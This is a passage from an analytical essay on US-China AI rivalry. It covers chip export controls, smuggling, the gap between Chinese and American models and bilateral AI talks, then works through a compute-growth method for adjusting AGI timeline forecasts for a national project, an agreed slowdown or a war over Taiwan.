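It is also unclear how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, China's own policy is reinforcing the US controls, much as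 Moscow's travel rules made the Western controls on Soviet computing more effective.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Its export control bureau had confirmed in May that Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (BIS (2026)), but they could still rent computing power from foreign data centre owners. The new rule is meant to stop this. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)).

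The size of the new limit matters more than the number of countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, needs special approval to provide covered Chinese users with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of top speed, these chips would need about five months to match the computing used for DeepSeek's R1, and more than two years to match GPT-4's. Chinese companies could still train models of early-2025 size abroad, but nothing near the frontier.

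Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is investigating (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. At $30,000–40,000 a chip, that would buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips. This is an upper limit for this one route, since some of the chips may not have gone to China.

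China's own chips do not yet fill the gap. In June 2025 the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but Chinese factories still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Bessent has said China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending the controls at the time.

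US export controls on AI chips, like the CoCom embargo on Soviet computing, mainly delay the country that is behind, so they probably have little effect on when the first AGI arrives. They may slightly help American laboratories by leaving them more chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap vary a lot, partly because some give it as a percentage and others in months.

| Source | Period | Gap |
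|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford index | Early 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Estimates cited by US senators | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Percentage differences in test scores make the gap between American and Chinese AI look smaller than it is. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. The best American model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, about 6% higher. But OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek's score in April, seven and a half months earlier. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called 3% the lowest gap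 on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), although Stanford had already published a smaller one from a different comparison.

The gap in months has risen and fallen without a clear trend. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then made the gap look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap had averaged 10–15% over the previous year. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages.

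That lead did not last long. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after new American releases (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Kimi K3 was also weaker on harder tests. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying American models.

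A range of four to nine months fits most of this evidence. The range covers only released models, so it leaves out any lead American laboratories have in unreleased ones.

Chinese developers stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and that xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3, which came out a month later and scored about the same. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because R1 reasons at length before answering and that version of Grok 3 did not. Still, it shows that a large advantage in chips can produce only a modest lead.

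### What the two sides learn from each other

Contact between American and Chinese AI researchers has shrunk. Leading American laboratories publish much less about their methods than they did before 2022. Chinese officials have discouraged top AI researchers from travelling to the United States, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell its models to companies with majority Chinese ownership. US officials accuse Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers, and are trying to stop it.

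Chinese companies have become the main source of strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and adapt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Researchers in any country can therefore work with a model only a few months behind the best closed ones, even if American laboratories publish nothing.

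The loss to science is therefore probably smaller than the one Allied and German scientists suffered in the First World War. Secrecy between American companies may cause a larger loss, since these companies hold most of the frontier knowledge. That secrecy comes mainly from commercial competition.

The flow of technology from the United States to China matters more for the size of the gap. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it produces at home and those it takes from American work through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. No one has reliably measured the second part. If it is large, China's progress depends on America's, and much of the apparent race is China following the United States.

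### The race as an argument against rules

Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Companies make similar arguments when they have something to gain. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its right to train on copyrighted material. Nvidia long cited the race in arguing for fewer limits on its sales, saying that bans would push Chinese customers towards Huawei.

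Appeals to competition with China don't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Removing rules has probably saved American developers little time so far, because few rules were slowing them. Congress has never required a licence to train a large model. California's main law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get approval before training or releasing a model. China's experience also suggests that developers can progress quickly under rules. Since August 2023 the country has required companies to pass a security assessment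 before offering many AI services to the public, and its developers narrowed the gap with American ones under that system.

The race argument may matter far more for the rules it keeps governments from adopting. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping both rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development. If governments would otherwise have imposed a long pause, rivalry is bringing AGI forward by roughly the length of that pause, but forecasts that assume the recent pace will continue already include this effect.

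### Is China's government racing to AGI?

Much of China's policy points to goals other than AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, leaves out AGI and aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese leaders also regularly call for self-reliance in technology. The shortage of H200 orders fits these priorities, since a government that put AGI first would want the best chips available, whoever made them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both the limits they face and Beijing's priorities. Bloomberg Intelligence likewise found that they take a leaner approach than American laboratories, even if it means somewhat lower performance.

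Chinese companies' open model releases are further evidence that their government does not expect AGI to decide the balance of power. If it did, it would probably not let them give their best models to American competitors. In earlier rivalries, the United States guarded its bomb designs, and the Soviet Union denied for 20 years that it had tried to land on the Moon.

There is also evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the company's goal. The requests to export 3.4 million chips suggest strong demand from Chinese companies, whatever their government prefers. Investors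 also back these companies. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue (CAISI 2026).

Chinese efficiency is harder to interpret. Companies with few chips have to be efficient whether or not they want AGI, so we can't infer from their efficiency what they would do with more chips. The licences for the H200 offered a partial test, and few orders followed, but that could be because officials pressured the buyers.

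Most likely, Chinese companies are trying to build the most advanced AI while their government mainly wants widespread use of AI and independence from American suppliers. This resembles Germany's wartime atomic bomb project more than the Moon race, though Germany had no companies trying to build a bomb. A secret state project is possible, but it would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to get and hard to hide. If Beijing begins to pool its companies' chips or stops them from releasing their best models, forecasters would have good reason to revise this view.

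American officials' belief that they are racing China could speed up AI even if they are wrong, but so far they have acted on it mostly through chip controls.

### Rivals who talk to each other

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their Washington summit in September, the White House said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and some have compared it to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but it set up working groups that may keep disputes from escalating (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up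 AI safety channel* (2026)).

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi still disagreed over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

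None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They make a limit easier to negotiate later, because it would need something like a dialogue and an incident channel. Good relations can also weaken the controls. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The United States could also slow down alone, and tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what would then happen to its lead over China. Suppose China is eight months behind, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and American laboratories cut their speed by half. If all of China's progress is home-grown, it catches up in 16 months. If half of its progress comes from American work and slows in proportion, China advances at three quarters of its old speed and takes 32 months. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why controls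 on copying and smuggling could make a slowdown easier to accept. Controls may then delay AGI more by making American restraint safer than by directly holding back Chinese developers.

| Channel | Position in late 2026 | Likely effect on when AGI first arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Public spending tied to rivalry is about 0.04% of US GDP a year; private AI spending is about 1% and mostly commercial | Slightly earlier |
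| Government programmes | No national project in either country | None yet |
| Denial | China four to nine months behind; licences for 880,000 chips, then tighter rules on renting | Little; it mainly delays China |
| Knowledge | Less contact between researchers, but strong Chinese open-weight models | Slightly later |
| Rules | No American limit on training; both leaders reject a slowdown | Earlier if a pause would otherwise have happened, but most forecasts already assume none |
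| Agreements | A dialogue, an incident channel and a promise on military decisions | None yet; later if they lead to limits on development |

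## How far to move an AGI forecast

To adjust for rivalry, a forecaster needs a starting forecast, a way to estimate how many months extra resources would save, and some view of how the rivalry might develop. The published numbers are good enough for a rough calculation.

### Read the forecast's conditions first

The 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues give for their Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately and substantially slow development. In August, the same group made a similar assumption in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that developers would go as fast as was technically feasible. They forecast when AI would be so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using the AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January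 2030. They differed even more on the date by which they were 90% sure it would happen, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts, who estimated the year in which more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that happened before 2100. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), the panel's test requires AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. That is easier than beating top experts at virtually everything, which Lifland and colleagues think has a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028, so the choice of test can't explain why the panel's median is more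 than twenty years later. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. That prediction is of little use to a forecaster because nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

There are good reasons to lean towards the earlier dates. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected even slower progress. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such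 as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and a test based on 90% of non-physical work is closer to those measures than to mathematics.

The conditions also determine which later steps apply. The panel's question assumed nothing about policy, so its members have presumably already allowed for wars and regulation, and adding these to the 2050 date would count them twice. They do need to be added to the dates Lifland and colleagues give.

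### The speed-up that rivalry did not cause

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because of the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland's group, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone in the group thought 2027 was likely.

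Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster AI research must be going. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows tenfold. For effective compute to grow twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, software progress must speed up about 2.7 times. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3.

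Better software comes from researchers' ideas and the compute to test them. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of the researchers' output, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much output. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' output by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

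The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tasks mostly had clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

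According to Lorica, METR's team is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training compute faster, and money for compute is the main thing rivalry could have supplied. So a forecaster who in November moved to an earlier AGI date should not attribute that change to rivalry with China. The acceleration also means that any extra compute would bring AGI forward by less time, as the arithmetic below shows.

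### Leave out what the trend already contains

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those figures already reflect any effect that fear of China had on investors and officials, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them and then adds more for that fear counts it twice.

The remedy is to list what has changed since the data ended and adjust only for those changes. A new public budget or a law that pooled companies' chips would count, but another speech about winning would not.

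The trend in AI compute already includes some of the pooling that a national project would do, because the leading companies' share is growing through the market. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that OpenAI's share was also rising, since its compute had grown about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. If the top two companies kept gaining share at that rate from a combined 20%, they would hold about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years, so a government would have less left to pool the longer it waited.

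### Turn extra compute into time

Suppose that AGI needs some fixed amount of effective compute, and that the amount available multiplies by G every year. A one-off gain that multiplies it by M then brings the date forward by

time gained = ln M / ln G years

The amount of effective compute that AGI needs cancels out of the formula, so the forecaster doesn't have to know it. But the formula assumes that more effective compute leads to AGI at all, which did not hold for the rule-based systems of the 1980s. It also assumes that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate after the gain.

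Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that pooling the country's AI compute, without new money, would give one project 4 to 5 times as much as the largest company had. With M = 4.5 and compute growing fourfold a year, the gain is ln 4.5 / ln 4, or about 1.1 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models of a given ability about threefold a year. If training becomes more efficient at the same rate, G is 12 and the gain falls to 0.6 years. If progress as a whole then doubles in speed, each year brings two years' growth, so G becomes 144 and the gain falls to 0.3 years.

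These inputs need updating. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta add up to roughly 6.3 million, so pooling the five developers' chips would give M = 3.7. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a public set of estimates for leading developers, so anyone can repeat the calculation as the shares change.

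The growth rate, G, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at five times a year. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) gives a guess of 6.3. Multiplying five for compute by ten for software gives a G of 50.

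| Yearly growth in effective compute | G | Months gained if M = 4.5 | Months gained if M = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4 times, software unchanged | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Compute 4 times, software 3 times | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| The same, at twice the pace | 144 | 4 | 3 |
| Compute 5 times, software 10 times | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, at twice the pace | 2,500 | 2 | 2 |

With current inputs, pooling the five companies' compute saves about four months, or between three and seven across the range for software.

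The same formula also estimates the effect of the current rivalry. If the rivalry accounts for a tenth of private AI spending, which is a generous estimate, it has multiplied compute by about 1.11. At G = 50, that would make AGI arrive ten days earlier.

A pooled project could gain more than four months, because it would have more compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. If ideas and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, 3.7 times the compute would speed up software research by √3.7, or about 1.9 times. If the easy ideas then ran out, leaving software 1.9 times better than it would have been, the total gain would be 3.7 × √3.7, or about 7.1 times, which equals six months of progress.

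The project could also do worse. Suppose security rules stopped researchers from sharing results, and software improved fivefold a year instead of tenfold. The project would then fall behind by a factor of two every year, which would cancel even a sevenfold gain in less than three years. The statistical studies of secrecy don't show whether the loss would be that large, but they found losses often enough that a forecaster should not assume there would be none.

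### What has overtaken Epoch's two years

Forecasters who want a larger shift may cite Epoch AI's July 2025 estimate of two years for a national project. The project would train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations by the end of 2027. It would need about 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

Arden Berg and Anson Ho, who made the estimate, assumed that the government would have ample political support to start the project, take over private compute and spend the same share of GDP as Apollo did. They thought gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 could supply the electricity if the government gave the project priority. They did not account for how such large orders would affect chip prices. They also warned that each jump in scale needs trial runs, which take time regardless of funding.

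Even on those assumptions, two years of compute growth makes an AGI date earlier by much less than two years. If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases by a factor of 16 in two years, which at G = 50 moves the date eight and a half months earlier.

The case has since weakened further, partly because of how much companies now spend on AI. Their spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, several times Apollo's share of GDP. A government that added $244 billion a year would raise the total by about a quarter, which would move an AGI forecast three weeks earlier.

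The project's timetable is also no longer achievable. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which could do about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations in 100 days, a twentieth of what the project needed. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so if a government ordered one today, it would open around the start of 2029. A project might spread one training run over many sites, but companies can try that too.

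Finally, the trend in the size of training runs has become steeper. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, somebody will reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in the spring of 2029 without a national project. Even a project that had met Epoch AI's timetable would have been about 15 months ahead, not two years.

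Growth in compute may slow, which would make a one-off gain worth more. About a third of the past scaling of training runs came from making them longer, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. The gain from pooling would rise only from 4.0 months to 4.4, because software accounts for most of the growth.

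### Subtract the set-up time

A government project has no effect on AI progress until it is running. Congress or the president has to create it, and the companies will probably sue or bargain. Staff need security clearances and somewhere to work. Engineers have to link chips from different makers, in different places, so that they can work on one job. Some of this can be done quickly. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in a little over four months, when 16 months would have been fast, but it was one company using one kind of chip.

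The forecaster first finds the date when the project would take effect, which is its start date plus its set-up time. If AGI would have arrived before then without the project, the project saves no time. Otherwise, it saves the time given by the formula or the time between the two dates, whichever is shorter. The forecaster then subtracts any work lost in the move.

If Congress creates a project in June 2027 and pooling takes nine months, the project takes effect in March 2028. That is too late to change a forecast of December 2027, but it would move a 2030 forecast four months earlier, or two if the researchers lose two months of progress while changing employers.

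An AGI timeline spreads probability over many possible dates, so the rule applies to each date separately. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI as good as top experts has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a project that takes effect in March 2028 would come too late to affect that share of the probability. So the earlier a forecaster expects AGI, the less a national project can bring it forward.

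### Weigh four futures

The last step combines the ways the rivalry could go. The starting forecast is invented, lies between those of Lifland and colleagues and the expert panel, and assumes that things carry on as they are. It gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 45% by 2028, 55% by 2029, 70% by 2031, 85% by 2036 and 100% by 2056, with the probability spread evenly between those dates. The median is mid-2029, and the mean is spring 2032 because the small chance of a very late date pulls the average later.

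The probabilities of the four futures are illustrative. In each future that differs from the present course, the change takes effect at the end of 2027.

| Future | Probability | What changes | Average shift in that future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 75% | Nothing | None |
| National project | 10% | Pooled compute gains 4 months | 2.7 months earlier |
| Agreed slowdown | 10% | Progress runs at half speed for two years | 7.5 months later |
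| War over Taiwan | 5% | Training compute stops growing for three years | 8.5 months later |

The average shifts are smaller than the full effects because 30% of the probability falls before the end of 2027, too early for any of the changes to affect it. The table's figures for the national project are based on a start in mid-2027 and only six months of set-up, which is optimistic.

The agreed slowdown would delay AGI by a year, since two years at half speed produce one year's progress. Several AI companies' leaders have asked for something like it. In a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces on his website, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk about AI, not to limit it, so a 10% chance of an agreed slowdown may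 be too high.

War would matter because it could disrupt the supply of chips. Dean estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC accounts for about 90% of the production that matters for AI chips. If a war stopped training compute from growing while software kept improving tenfold a year, progress would run at ln 10 / ln 50, or 59%, of its normal pace. Three years at that pace would delay progress by about 15 months. Epoch AI points out that war might also make governments more willing to pay for a national project, but the project would have trouble getting chips.

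Under these assumptions, weighting the rivalry's four possible futures together moves the mean AGI date 0.9 months later than in the starting forecast and the median 1.1 months later.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter. Any extra probability comes out of the present course.

| Assumption changed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 months later | 1.1 months later |
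| National project is 30% likely | 0.4 later | 0.3 later |
| National project gains 13 months | 0.4 later | 0.3 later |
| Both of these | 1.2 earlier | 2.2 earlier |
| War is 15% likely | 1.8 later | 1.9 later |
| Slowdown is 30% likely | 2.4 later | 3.5 later |
| Slowdown is a complete halt for five years | 4.4 later | 2.7 later |
| AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 | 0.5 later | No change |

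The probability and length of the slowdown affect the result most. The national project gets most of the attention, but tripling its probability and giving it the largest gain in the earlier table brings the median forward by only two months.

Because the long halt is unlikely, it can move the mean forecast date a lot while barely changing the median. A more likely short slowdown moves the median more than the mean, so a forecaster should report both.

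Rivalry could have its largest effect by preventing an agreement to halt frontier training. Suppose that without rivalry, governments would have had a 30% chance of halting it for five years, and that rivalry has cut that chance to zero. Rivalry would then have brought the mean AGI date forward by about a year, far more than the spending it prompted has. Nobody knows the real probability. Forecasts that assume no slowdown already include this shift.

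### Mistakes to look for

You can usually spot double counting in how a forecast is worded. The forecaster gives a trend, then subtracts some months because of "the race", but can't name an event since the trend's last data point that would justify the change.

When a forecast moves by a year or more because of a national project, the forecaster has usually mistaken years of compute growth for years until AGI, or used a growth rate from before software improved so fast. Asking for G is a way to check, because a value of 4 or 5 leaves out software progress.

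Some forecasters move the whole timeline by the same amount, including the chance that AGI arrives in the next few months, even though new projects take time to set up. Others only ever move it earlier, because they consider a Manhattan Project but not a treaty or a war, either of which could delay AGI. Another mistake is to compare a forecast of 2027 with one of 2050 without accounting for their different tests for AGI.

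False precision is the hardest mistake to spot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. This shift of about two years within eight months came almost entirely from evidence about what AI could do. By comparison, a one-month adjustment for rivalry is too small to include in the headline figure. It is more practical to leave the date unchanged and update the probabilities in the table of futures when Congress funds a project, when the two governments agree a limit on training, or when ships start to gather around Taiwan.
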